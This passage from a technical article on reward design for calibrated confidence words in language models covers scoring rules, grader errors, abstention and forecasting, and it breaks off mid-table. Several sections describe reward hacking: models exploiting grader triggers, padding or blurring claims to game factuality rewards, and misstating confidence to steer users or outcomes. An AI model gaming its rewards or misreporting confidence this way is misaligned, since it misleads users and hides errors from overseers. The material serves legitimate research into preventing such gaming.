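The test works well on certainty-based marking, a scheme that Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, introduced for medical students in 1994. The student picks a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 after each answer. A right answer scores 1, 2 or 3 marks, and a wrong one scores 0, −2 or −6. Going from level 1 to level 2 gains 1 mark if the answer is right and loses 2 if it is wrong, so the threshold is 2/3 and the weight is 3. Going from level 2 to level 3 gains 1 or loses 4, so the threshold is 4/5 and the weight is 5. Every right answer also earns one extra mark, so even a guess at level 1 is better than leaving the question blank.

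Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, describes three other schemes, and the formula gives the thresholds for all of them.

| Scheme | Marks if right | Marks if wrong | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL's standard scheme | 1, 2, 3 | 0, −2, −6 | 67%, 80% |
| UCL's trial scheme for questions with more than two options | 1, 2, 3 | 0, −1, −4 | 50%, 75% |
| A similar-looking scheme used elsewhere | 1, 2, 3 | −1, −2, −3 | 50%, 50% |
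| Hassmen and Hunt's five-level scheme | 20, 54, 74, 94, 100 | 10, −8, −32, −64, −120 | 35%, 55%, 62%, 90% |

The scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 fails the test. Its average mark is the level multiplied by 2p − 1, so level 3 is best whenever p is above 50%, leaving the question blank is best whenever p is below 50%, and there is never a reason to choose level 1 or 2. Gardner-Medwin points out that students who followed their teachers' advice to use these levels when unsure would score lower than brash students. A language model trained on a table like this would have the same incentive to drop the middle words.

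Hassmen and Hunt's scheme passes, but its third level covers only about seven percentage points. This is hard to see from the marks, so a designer who wanted evenly spaced levels would probably miss it.

### What happened in medical exams

Certainty-based marking is useful evidence because thousands of people have used a strictly proper table with real stakes. Students first used it for voluntary practice. In *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, Gardner-Medwin reports on 107 practice sessions from 1995 in which students saw 6,950 true-or-false questions. They got 56% right at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3. Each average falls in the range where that level gives the highest expected mark.

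The average of 83% for level 3 is a little low, though. Level 3 covers 80% to 100%, and it should include everything a student knows for certain. *Using certainty-based marking*, from the online learning platform Moodle, which offers the same marking scheme, suggests that around 90% would be ideal. The lower average suggests that students also used level 3 for some answers that belonged at level 2. In four sessions, the overconfidence was too large to be chance.

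For exams, Gardner-Medwin (2006), in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, analyzed 17 papers, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. The analysis compared certainty-based scores with the plain number of right answers:

- **Reliability.** Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the questions in an exam rank the students, was 92.4% with certainty-based marking and 88.7% without it. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, ordinary marking would need about 55% more questions to catch up.
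- **Prediction.** The certainty-based score on half the questions predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the number of right answers did (a correlation of 0.829 against 0.814).
- **Weak students.** In the bottom third of each class, the correlation between scores on the two halves was 0.560 with certainty-based marking and 0.428 without it.

The prediction result is the most convincing, because both scores had to predict the same thing. It means the students' certainty levels contained information about what they knew. However, these are not quite the results of the raw marking scheme, because Gardner-Medwin first raised the scores of students who had misjudged their certainty. The average increase was 1.2%.

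The adjustments also show that students were more often underconfident than overconfident. Adjustments for underconfidence exceeded 2% on 18% of papers, compared with 3.1% of papers for overconfidence. Students were more cautious in exams than in practice sessions, although both used the same table and thresholds.

Attitudes to risk are a likely reason. Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021), in *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, modeled the choices of 334 physiotherapy students in six exams whose marking also rewarded truthful reports. Students tended to avoid risk and understate their certainty when their chance of being right was high, and to gamble and overstate it when their chance was low. The proof above assumes that the person or model wants the highest average reward. This isn't quite true of students, but it fits reinforcement learning better because the average reward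 is the stated objective.

Gardner-Medwin and Moodle both number the confidence levels because people interpret labels like "very sure" differently. Students see the marks for each level, so the table alone defines what the levels mean. A reward for confidence words differs because a language model's readers never see the reward table and have to rely on the words.

Even students who could see the marks didn't always adapt to them. Relatively inexperienced users answered over 10,000 practice questions under the trial scheme, which had thresholds of 50% and 75%, but their choices seemed to fit the standard thresholds of 67% and 80% better. People may already have their own idea of what "low", "mid" and "high" mean, much as a model uses "likely" in its own way before training.

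### Paying crowd workers: "double or nothing"

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, applied a similar idea to people who label data online for small payments. The employer mixes in some questions whose answers are already known and bases each worker's pay on those. Shah and Zhou multiply the rewards instead of adding them.

In the simplest version, workers either answer a question or choose "I'm not sure". With a threshold of 50% and three questions whose answers are known, the payment starts at 10 cents and doubles with every right answer, up to 80 cents. One wrong answer reduces it to zero, and skipping leaves it unchanged. If a worker has probability p of being right, answering multiplies the expected payment by 2p, so it pays more than skipping exactly when p is above 50%.

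Shah and Zhou extend this to several levels of confidence. The employer sets the thresholds between neighboring levels, and also the probability at which each level becomes better than skipping. Suppose the thresholds are 50% and 80%, and the top level should beat skipping above 66.7%. Their formula then gives these multipliers:

| Response | Multiplier if right | Multiplier if wrong | Expected multiplier |
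|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderately sure | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 + 2p/3 |
| Absolutely sure | 3/2 | 0 | 3p/2 |

For a single question, this table is the general table with weights of 2/3 and 5/6 and 1 added to every reward. The top level starts to beat skipping at a probability equal to the average of the two thresholds, using the same weights. Choosing that probability therefore also sets the ratio between the weights.

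Multiplying across questions preserves honesty if the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent. The expected product is then the product of the expected multipliers, so the worker does best by maximizing each one separately. Shah and Zhou prove that, for given thresholds, no other truthful payment rule gives the minimum payment to a worker who marks every attempted answer with the highest confidence and gets them all wrong.

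Their rule also pays guessers much less. On three two-option questions with a maximum of 80 cents, someone who guesses every answer averages 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under a truthful rule that adds the rewards. But an employer can't pay only the minimum to everyone who gets nothing right, including those who skip every question. Skipping would then earn no more than a wrong answer, so workers who knew nothing would have no reason to admit it.

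Shah and Zhou tested their rules on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They ran nine tasks, with 35 workers for each of three payment schemes. Workers who could skip questions or state their confidence made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar total cost. Answers with higher stated confidence were also right more often. When Shah and Zhou combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the option to skip often cut the error rate by half or more.

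These results show that the approach is practical, but they don't show that the payment rule caused the improvement. The comparison group had neither the new payments nor the option to skip, and skipping alone may have removed many bad guesses. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rules after such short exposure.

When a response contains several claims, each with its own confidence word, adding the rewards seems safer than multiplying them. Multiplying relies on the claims being independent, but claims in one response often depend on each other, and one confident error would wipe out the reward for everything else. With addition, the thresholds stay in place however the claims are related, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

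### Why a standard score can put the threshold in the wrong place

Instead of building a table, a designer could give each word a representative number and apply the Brier or logarithmic score to it. For example, if "likely" should cover 66–90% and "very likely" 90–100%, the designer could use the midpoints and score the words as if the model had stated 0.78 and 0.95.

Under the Brier score, stating q instead of p costs (q − p)², so the model does best with whichever number is closer to p. The threshold is halfway between them, at 0.865 instead of the intended 0.90. Under the logarithmic score, "very likely" gains ln(0.95/0.78) = 0.197 on "likely" if the answer is right and loses ln(0.22/0.05) = 1.482 if it is wrong. The threshold is therefore

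1.482 ÷ (0.197 + 1.482) = 0.883

With the Brier score, a model that follows its incentives will say "very likely" for answers with an 87% or 89% chance of being right. If probabilities between 86.5% and 100% are equally common, about a quarter of the answers marked "very likely" will have probabilities below the published range. The reward sets the wrong threshold, so further training would only make the model follow it more exactly.

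The two scores disagree because they weight thresholds differently. A scoring rule for percentages is like a reward table with a threshold at every point on the scale. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic score weights each threshold t in proportion to 1 ÷ [t(1 − t)], which grows towards both ends. When only two numbers are available, the better choice switches from the lower to the higher at the weighted average of all the thresholds between them. Equal weights put that point at the midpoint, and the logarithmic score's extra weight near 1 moves it higher.

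Tan and colleagues prove a general result (their Theorem 8) for rewards that favor both accuracy and honest confidence when the model can state only certain values. Under mild additional assumptions, the best report is either the nearest available value above the true probability or the nearest one below, because the expected reward rises as the stated confidence approaches the true probability from either side. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two is better. If the model can state any whole percentage, this hardly matters, because either value is less than one point off. But with only 0.78 and 0.95 available, the theorem allows the best report to switch from one to the other anywhere in the 17-point gap between them.

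Representative numbers work with the Brier score when every intended threshold is halfway between neighboring numbers. This is true of the survey-based thresholds and of five equal ranges represented by their midpoints. For the equal ranges, using 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the Brier score reproduces the five-word table above, apart from the scale and the constants.

For other ranges, adjusting the numbers can get awkward. To put the threshold at 90% while keeping "likely" at 78%, the designer would have to assign 102% to "very likely". The numbers also determine the weights, since the Brier weight at each threshold is twice the gap between the neighboring numbers. Starting from the thresholds avoids both problems.

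### Choosing the weights

Any positive weights give the same thresholds, so honesty doesn't determine the weights. The weights set how much the model loses by using the wrong word. If p is on one side of a threshold t and the model's word is on the other, that threshold adds w × |p − t| to the loss, where w is the threshold's weight.

One natural choice is to base the weights on what is at stake for readers. Suppose checking an answer takes a reader one minute, and relying on a wrong answer wastes ten. Compared with always checking, relying on the answer saves one minute if it is right and loses nine if it is wrong. The average saving is

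p − 9(1 − p) = 10(p − 0.9)

This is the bet from the general table, with a threshold of 0.9 and a weight of 10. For a reader who would lose only 2.5 minutes by relying on a wrong answer, the saving is 2.5(p − 0.6), so the threshold is 0.6 and the weight is 2.5. If the model has equal numbers of both readers, a table with these two thresholds and weights gives it an average reward equal to the total time it saves one reader of each type. In general, the weight is the time a reader loses by relying on a wrong answer, and the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the time checking takes to that loss.

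The weights also determine where the model gains by improving its estimate, for example by reasoning longer or checking its work. In the five-word table, an honest model with p = 0.8 earns 1.20 on average. Suppose a further check would show whether the answer belongs to a group that is right 70% of the time or one that is right 90% of the time, with both equally likely. The model would then earn an average of 0.90 in the first case and 1.60 in the second, or 1.25 overall, so the check adds 0.05 to its average reward.

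If a model's estimate is 70%, a check that would move it to either 65% or 75% doesn't raise the expected reward, because "likely" is the best word in both cases. Extra information raises the expected reward only when it could move the estimate across a threshold, and the increase is proportional to the weight at that threshold. If the designer most wants the model to distinguish 75% from 85%, they should put a large weight at 80%. If they also want it to distinguish 65% from 75%, they need to add another word to the list.

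Raising a weight has a cost. The next table changes only the weight at 80%, from 1 to 5.

| | Weight 1 at 80% | Weight 5 at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly likely", answer right | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| "Highly likely", answer wrong | −2.0 | −5.2 |
| Loss from saying "highly likely" at p = 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Loss from saying "about even" at p = 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Overstating by one word at p = 0.7 now loses five times as much reward on average, which gives training a clearer signal. But the difference between the top word's two rewards has doubled from 4 to 8, so the reward for a single answer depends more on luck. Within the table, only the ratios between the weights matter, but their overall size matters when the model has other incentives, such as people's preference for confident answers, because a larger weight makes a threshold harder to shift.

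With the larger weight, overstating confidence by one word at p = 0.7 also reduces the expected reward five times as much as understating it by one word. Tan and colleagues call this an underconfidence bias when overstating confidence anywhere on the scale loses more reward than understating it by the same amount. An ideal model would still choose the honest word, but one that can't estimate p precisely will tend to understate its confidence. Weights that rise with the threshold, like the 3 and 5 in certainty-based marking, encourage underconfidence, and weights that fall with it encourage overconfidence.

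Equal weights are a sensible default when the designer knows little about the readers. A higher weight makes sense at a threshold where readers change what they do, such as when they stop checking answers. It may also help at a threshold that few training answers come near, since mistakes there have little effect on the average reward.

### Questions with more than two outcomes

Everything so far assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. If the grader can also mark it "partly right", the model's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. These beliefs fill a triangle instead of a line, and each report should have the highest expected reward in one region of the triangle. The argument about lines still applies, because the expected reward for each report is still a weighted sum of the probabilities. Each region must therefore be convex, meaning it contains the whole straight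 line between any two of its points.

On a line, any division into intervals works. In a triangle, convex regions aren't enough. Suppose the designer wants these three reports:

- "reliable" if the chance of being fully right is at least 70%
- "probably partly right" if that chance is lower and "partly right" is more likely than "wrong"
- "probably wrong" if that chance is lower and "wrong" is more likely than "partly right"

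All three regions are convex, but no reward table produces them. "Reliable" would have to tie in expected reward with each lower report along their shared border. Both borders lie on the line where the chance of being fully right is 70%. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so reports that tie along part of a line tie along all of it. The two lower reports would therefore tie with each other along that whole line. They must also tie wherever "partly right" and "wrong" are equally likely. Two linear functions that are equal along two crossing lines are equal everywhere, so the rewards would never give the model a reason to choose one lower report over the other.

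The divisions that do work are called power diagrams. Each report r gets a point s in the same space as the beliefs and a number c, and a belief x belongs to the report with the smallest value of

‖x − s‖² − c

Here ‖x − s‖ is the ordinary distance between x and s. If every c is equal, each belief simply goes to the nearest point. Raising one report's c expands its region. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, extend Lambert and Shoham's result and give a short proof. Expanding the square produces ‖x‖² − 2s·x + ‖s‖² − c. The term ‖x‖² is the same for every report, so the smallest value belongs to the report with the largest

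2s·x + c − ‖s‖²

This is linear in the belief, so it can serve directly as the expected reward. Conversely, any reward table can be rewritten in this form, so its regions always make a power diagram. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (2017) applies the same condition to machine learning, where it determines which assignments of beliefs to reports a loss function can produce. Frongillo and Kash note that a linear program can check whether a proposed division is a power diagram.

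A designer who wants to report partial correctness can often avoid this geometry by asking two yes-or-no questions: whether the answer is fully right, and whether it is at least partly right. Each question gets its own confidence word and reward table, and the model receives the sum of the two rewards.

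## Deciding what counts as correct

A proper reward trains the model to predict its grade, so the grading rules determine what the confidence words mean. The rules also have to cover responses that are hard to call right or wrong, such as long answers, forecasts and "I don't know".

### How grading errors shift the words

Suppose a grader accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones. If an answer has probability p of being right, the grader accepts it with probability

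m = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

The model gets the highest expected reward by reporting m, the chance that the grader accepts its answer, instead of p, the chance that the answer is right. For a grader that accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, m = 0.2 + 0.75p. A model with a 30% chance of being right does best by reporting 42.5%, and one with a 70% chance does best by reporting 72.5%. The best report is never below 20% or above 95%.

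The next table shows what this grader does to five words with thresholds at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

| Word | Intended range | Range with this grader |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 0–20% | none |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 0–27% |
| About even | 40–60% | 27–53% |
| Likely | 60–80% | 53–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–100% | 80–100% |

"Highly likely" keeps its range because m and p happen to be equal at 80%. But "likely" now starts at 53%, and the model can no longer use its strongest warning.

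Errors like these do less harm when the reward is simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and finds that random errors mostly slow learning down. One training method it discusses, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with others to the same question. The comparison cancels b, and the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to a − b but keeps its direction. This doesn't protect confidence words, because each threshold is a fixed probability.

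A designer who knows a and b can correct the reward by replacing each threshold t with b + (a − b)t. In the example, the thresholds in the reward table become 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, which restores each word's intended range. Dividing the weights by a − b also restores the original loss for using the wrong word. The designer can estimate a and b by having people regrade a random sample of answers.

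*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) similarly uses estimated error rates to correct ordinary correctness rewards, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The correction gets noisier as a and b get closer, and if they are equal, the grades contain no information to recover.

### Errors that a formula can't correct

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for several kinds of grader. The last two columns apply the formula above to their figures. In the two rubric rows, a language model judged whether answers met individual criteria, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models.

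| Grader | Wrong accepted | Right rejected | Best report at 30% | Best report at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 27% | 63% |
| Language model, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 49% | 69% |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 20% | 43% |
| Weak model, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 35% | 68% |
| Weak model, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 43% | 73% |

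These rates are averages, and a single correction works only if they apply equally to all answers. In one study in the survey, a grader without reference answers rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter. A model that can tell hard problems from easy ones would learn to be underconfident on the hard ones, no matter what average correction is applied. Estimating the rates separately for each group of answers would help if the designer knows which groups matter.

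Wrong reference answers are harder to deal with when they match the model's own mistakes. In another study in the survey, researchers created such reference answers on purpose. A standard correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the reference answers helped.

The worst grading error is one the model can trigger at will. In one experiment, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's real accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a language-model grader tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Under a confidence reward, a model that has found such a trick would get the most reward by calling its empty answers "almost certain". It would be predicting its grades accurately, so its measured calibration would look excellent.

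The error rates also change as the model improves. One grader accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a stronger one. A designer should therefore measure the rates on the current model's answers throughout training. People should also regrade some of the answers that have the highest confidence word, because grader errors that the model exploits are most likely to show up there.

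### Confidence for each claim in a long answer

A biography can get the profession right and the birthplace wrong, so a single confidence word for the whole text isn't much use. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. In one example about stiff person syndrome, a rare autoimmune disorder, the model gives 8 to a correct description of the symptoms, 4 to the false claim that a lack of dopamine causes the disease, and 2 to the false claim that doctors usually treat it with antibiotics.

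During training, a frozen copy of the model compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and gives it a factuality score f between 0 and 1. If c is the stated confidence on the same scale, the reward is a rescaled average over all sentences of

f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

This is the logarithmic score with a partial grade in place of right or wrong. The model earns the highest expected score by reporting the average f for sentences of that kind. A confidence of 7 can therefore mean a 70% chance that the whole sentence is true, or near certainty that it is mostly true. Zhang and colleagues graded sentences rather than single claims because splitting the text into claims takes extra work. For confidence words, grading single claims seems worth the extra work because each word then has only one meaning.

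Their code also raises the rescaled score to the power of 1.5, which makes it slightly improper. If every sentence is either fully right or fully wrong, the threshold between 8 and 9 moves from 85.5% to 83.4%, and the one between 9 and 10 from 99.1% to 98.5%.

The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when each version rated the same fixed text. The training topics came from WildHallu, a collection of subjects that people had asked chatbots about. The biographies tested whether the skill carried over beyond those topics. Rank correlation measures how consistently more accurate sentences got higher confidence. LUQ, the strongest earlier method, generates several answers and checks whether they agree.

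| Method | ECE, training topics | Rank correlation, training topics | ECE, biographies | Rank correlation, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Supervised training | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| GRPO with the reward above | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |

The untrained model had a low ECE on the training topics, but its confidence scores barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. GRPO improved both the ECE and this distinction, and its calibration carried over well to biographies. Replacing the logarithmic score with squared error raised the ECE on the training topics to 0.087, and absolute error raised it to 0.108. When the trained models wrote their own answers, they were about 20 times faster than LUQ.

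GPT-4o graded the test sentences using the same kind of evidence. On a sample of 312 sentences, its scores correlated at 0.88 with the average of two people's scores, which correlated at 0.91 with each other. The grades are therefore fairly reliable, though the sample is small.

DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues used the same text in both. The preferred response had the factuality scores as its confidence numbers, and the rejected one had random numbers. Because the text was the same, this trains the model's confidence without rewarding changes to its claims. But if sentences were scored only as fully right or fully wrong, the preferred confidence would always be 0 or 10, never a number in between.

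### Fewer, safer and vaguer claims

A proper reward makes the confidence word honest for a given claim, but it doesn't make the model choose useful claims. Suppose a biography contains two claims that are each 95% likely to be right and a third, "born in 1947", that is 70% likely. In the five-word table with equal weights, the average rewards for honest confidence words are 1.80, 1.80 and 0.90.

- **Averaging over claims** favors leaving things out. Dropping the birth year raises the average from 1.50 to 1.80.
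- **Adding up the rewards** favors padding. The birth year is worth keeping, but so is any number of obvious facts, at up to 2.0 each.
- **Adding up Brier penalties** favors silence, because every uncertain claim has a negative expected reward.

Under all three, a model can earn more reward by being vague. For example, replacing an exact birth year with "born in the 1940s" doubles that claim's reward from 0.90 to 1.80 if the decade has a 95% chance of being right.

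*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that models exploited this kind of incentive. The reward didn't involve confidence reports, but it included the share of claims that a fact-checking system could support, which a model can raise by making easier claims. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

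Their full reward has three parts. If an answer contains T claims and F of them are supported, it earns F ÷ (T + 1) for precision, λ ln(1 + F) for detail, and μ if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these parts. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

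| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail reward | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large detail reward | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

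Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest share of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred those answers least often. The model was adding true but less relevant general statements. Chen and colleagues also report that rewarding factuality alone can make answers much shorter. That didn't happen in this comparison, possibly because dividing by T + 1 gives a single correct claim only half the reward of a long, flawless answer.

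The opposite problem arises when the reward counts how many checklist items an answer covers. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found that models gamed this kind of reward too, and reduced the problem by also requiring every part of an answer to be necessary and correct.

Zhang and colleagues looked for similar gaming in LoVeC and found none. After GRPO, average answer length went from 134 words to 131, and factuality from 0.72 to 0.73. The variety of content and vocabulary hardly changed. These checks rule out very short or repetitive answers, but they could miss a shift from exact years to decades, which would barely change length or vocabulary.

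For confidence words, a designer can add a bonus for correct claims that are specific and relevant, and give the same bonus whichever word the model uses so that the thresholds stay in place. In the birth-year example, giving the exact year instead of the decade lowers the confidence reward by 0.90. The exact year is right 70% of the time, so its bonus has to exceed 0.90 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29, if the decade gets no bonus. Alternatively, the designer can list in advance the questions that an answer must settle, which leaves the model less room to choose easy ones.

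### Questions with several acceptable answers

If a question has three equally good answers and the answer key lists only one, chosen at random, a correct answer matches the key a third of the time, so the model scores best by calling that answer "unlikely". A complete key solves this, but the designer may also want the model to give several answers, each with its own confidence.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains Qwen3-8B to list three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. Each confidence refers to one answer only, so the confidences may add up to more than 1 when several answers can be right. When only one can be right, a format rule keeps the total at 1 or below, which doesn't lower an honest model's reward.

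On a medical dataset where several diagnoses fit each patient, the model trained to give multiple answers found an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per patient. A model trained to give one answer with a confidence found 0.65 when sampled three times. The multi-answer model's first answer had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, about as good as the single-answer model's 0.02. But that first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so a user who wants just one diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model.

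The method worked less well on HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary information removed. The correct answer was among the model's three answers less than 30% of the time, but the model kept giving confidences that added up to 1. The ECE for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer training. The reward favored lower totals, but the model rarely tried them, so training had little to reinforce. Separate confidence words might weaken this habit because, unlike percentages, they have no obvious total.

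### Scoring "I don't know"

"I don't know" contains no answer to grade, so the designer has to choose its reward directly. If that reward is a fixed amount c, "I don't know" is the best response whenever every confidence word has an expected reward below c.

If "I don't know" is scored as a wrong answer given with full confidence, the model never has a reason to say it. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) gave a missing forecast a reward of −1, the worst possible Brier reward. An honest forecast never averages less than −0.25, so giving one is always better than giving none. In testing, they scored missing forecasts at −0.25 instead, the same as a forecast of 50%.

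A reward of zero sounds neutral, but its effect depends on the other rewards. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, used a score of 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer with confidence q and −q² for a wrong one. The average reward for honest confidence is

p(1 − (1 − p)²) − (1 − p)p² = p²

This is positive for every p above zero, so a model that could earn 0 by abstaining would almost never do so.

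The designer can encourage the model to abstain below a chosen probability by setting c, the reward for saying "I don't know", to the expected reward for an honest answer at that probability. In the five-word table, an honest answer earns 0.20 at p = 0.4. With c = 0.20, the model does best by saying "I don't know" below 40%, and it no longer uses "unlikely" or "highly unlikely". Raising c to 0.30 raises the threshold to 45%.

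A designer can also treat "I don't know" as a separate report alongside a best guess. The model always produces the guess and a confidence word, the grader scores both as usual, and the interface hides the guess when the confidence is low. This seems the best choice for training because the designer can still measure how often the hidden guesses are right, and can change the cutoff later without retraining.

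"Nobody can know this from the text provided" is a claim about the question, so the grader should mark it right or wrong and score its confidence word as it would for any other answer.

### Forecasts graded by later events

Questions about the future avoid some of these grading problems because later events determine the correct answer. Turtel and colleagues used the Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each prompt included news headlines from before the forecast date. They trained first on 10,000 real questions and then added 100,000 generated ones. The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions. The trained model's results combine seven forecasts per question.

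| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, a much larger model from 2024, but was still well behind the market.

Waiting for events is slow, so Chandak and colleagues used a language model to generate about 52,000 questions from past news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. A second model rejected 60% of the first drafts, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question. The researchers also removed hints that gave away the answer, because a model trained with them got worse at forecasting. The answers are open-ended, so a grader still has to match names and phrases. The two language models used as graders agreed on about 97% of responses, and both were at least 95% accurate in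 a manual check.

In most of this work, the model receives its evidence ready-made. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, let the model search for news itself and forecast the same event on several dates, with a Brier reward for each forecast. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (These scores add up the errors for all possible outcomes, so they aren't comparable with the table above.)

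One paper divides a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from evidence it failed to find, and a reporting gap, which comes from misjudging the evidence it has. Training reduced both gaps. Honest confidence words require closing only the reporting gap, because a model can miss an important article and still be well calibrated about what it found.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains on live events. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and calculates the rewards once the outcomes are known. Because the model makes its forecasts before the events are decided, future information can't leak into the training data.

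### When the report changes the decision or the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cares only about its score and that the report doesn't affect what happens. Boutilier's example of a forecaster with an interest in the mayor's decision can be written as a reward table. Suppose users rely on answers marked "likely" or higher and check the rest, and the model gains an extra 0.1 whenever a user relies on its answer. With a weight of 1 at the 60% threshold, moving up from "about even" to "likely" adds (p − 0.6) + 0.1 to the expected reward, so the threshold falls to 50%.

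Subtracting 0.1 from every reward for "likely" and "highly likely" restores the original threshold. If the designer doesn't know the size of the extra gain, a larger weight makes the threshold fall less. With a weight of 5, it falls only to 58%. Boutilier proves more generally that the decision-maker can limit misreporting by making the score curve more sharply near the probabilities where the decision changes.

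A second problem arises when the user's choice determines which forecasts are graded. According to Boutilier, Othman and Sandholm were the first to treat this problem formally. Suppose a model proposes two fixes for a bug, one with a 60% chance of working and one with a 5% chance, and the user tries only the one with higher stated confidence. Under the Brier reward, an honest report averages −0.24 on the good fix and −0.05 on the bad one. The model therefore earns more by understating its confidence in the good fix so that the user tries the bad one. The five-word table removes this incentive because honest reports earn more as the chance of success rises, but it still gives the model no reason to be accurate about the untested fix. During training, the designer can avoid the problem by testing both fixes.

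Finally, a forecast can change the event itself. Oesterheld and colleagues have studied proper scoring rules for such "performative predictions". Suppose a student asks a model about the chance of passing an exam, and a higher forecast encourages the student, so that the chance becomes 0.3 + 0.5q, where q is the forecast. A forecast of 60% is exactly right and gets an average Brier reward of −0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to only 80%, so it is 20 points too high, but it gets a better average reward of −0.20 because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

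Training on past events removes this incentive, since a forecast can't change what has already happened. In live training the incentive can remain, so the designer should keep the forecasts away from anyone who could act on them until the outcome is known. Neither precaution helps when the model produces the outcome itself, as it does whenever it answers a question. Under the Brier reward alone, it could earn the most by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence. Adding a correctness bonus of 1 removes this incentive, because an honest report then averages p², which is never less than the 0 that a deliberately wrong answer earns.

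## Training a model on the reward

A reward table determines which confidence word earns the highest average reward. Training has to teach the model to use that word from a limited number of graded answers. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One lets the model choose a word and rewards that choice. The other scores every word on the list and adjusts all their probabilities together.

### Rewarding the word the model chooses

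In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. For each question, the model first wrote an answer. The researchers then held that answer fixed, had the model generate a confidence number from 0 to 10, and rewarded only the number. Since the reward doesn't act on the answer, it gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, and accuracy stayed at 63%.

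The reward is the logarithmic score of the number divided by 10. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the researchers replaced 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999, then rescaled the rewards to run from −1 to 1. A right answer gets a reward of 1.00 with a "10" and 0.97 with a "9", while a wrong answer gets −1.00 and 0.33 respectively. Going from "9" to "10" therefore gains 0.03 if the answer is right and loses 1.33 if it is wrong, so "10" has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 97.8%. The threshold between "8" and "9" is 85.5%, so "9" covers chances from 85.5% to 97.8%. The meaning of "10" depends partly on the replacement values, since replacing 1 with 0.9999 instead would move the top threshold to 98.5%.

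The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the average reward and makes numbers whose reward exceeds that estimate more probable. The table shows the results on TriviaQA for five models.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
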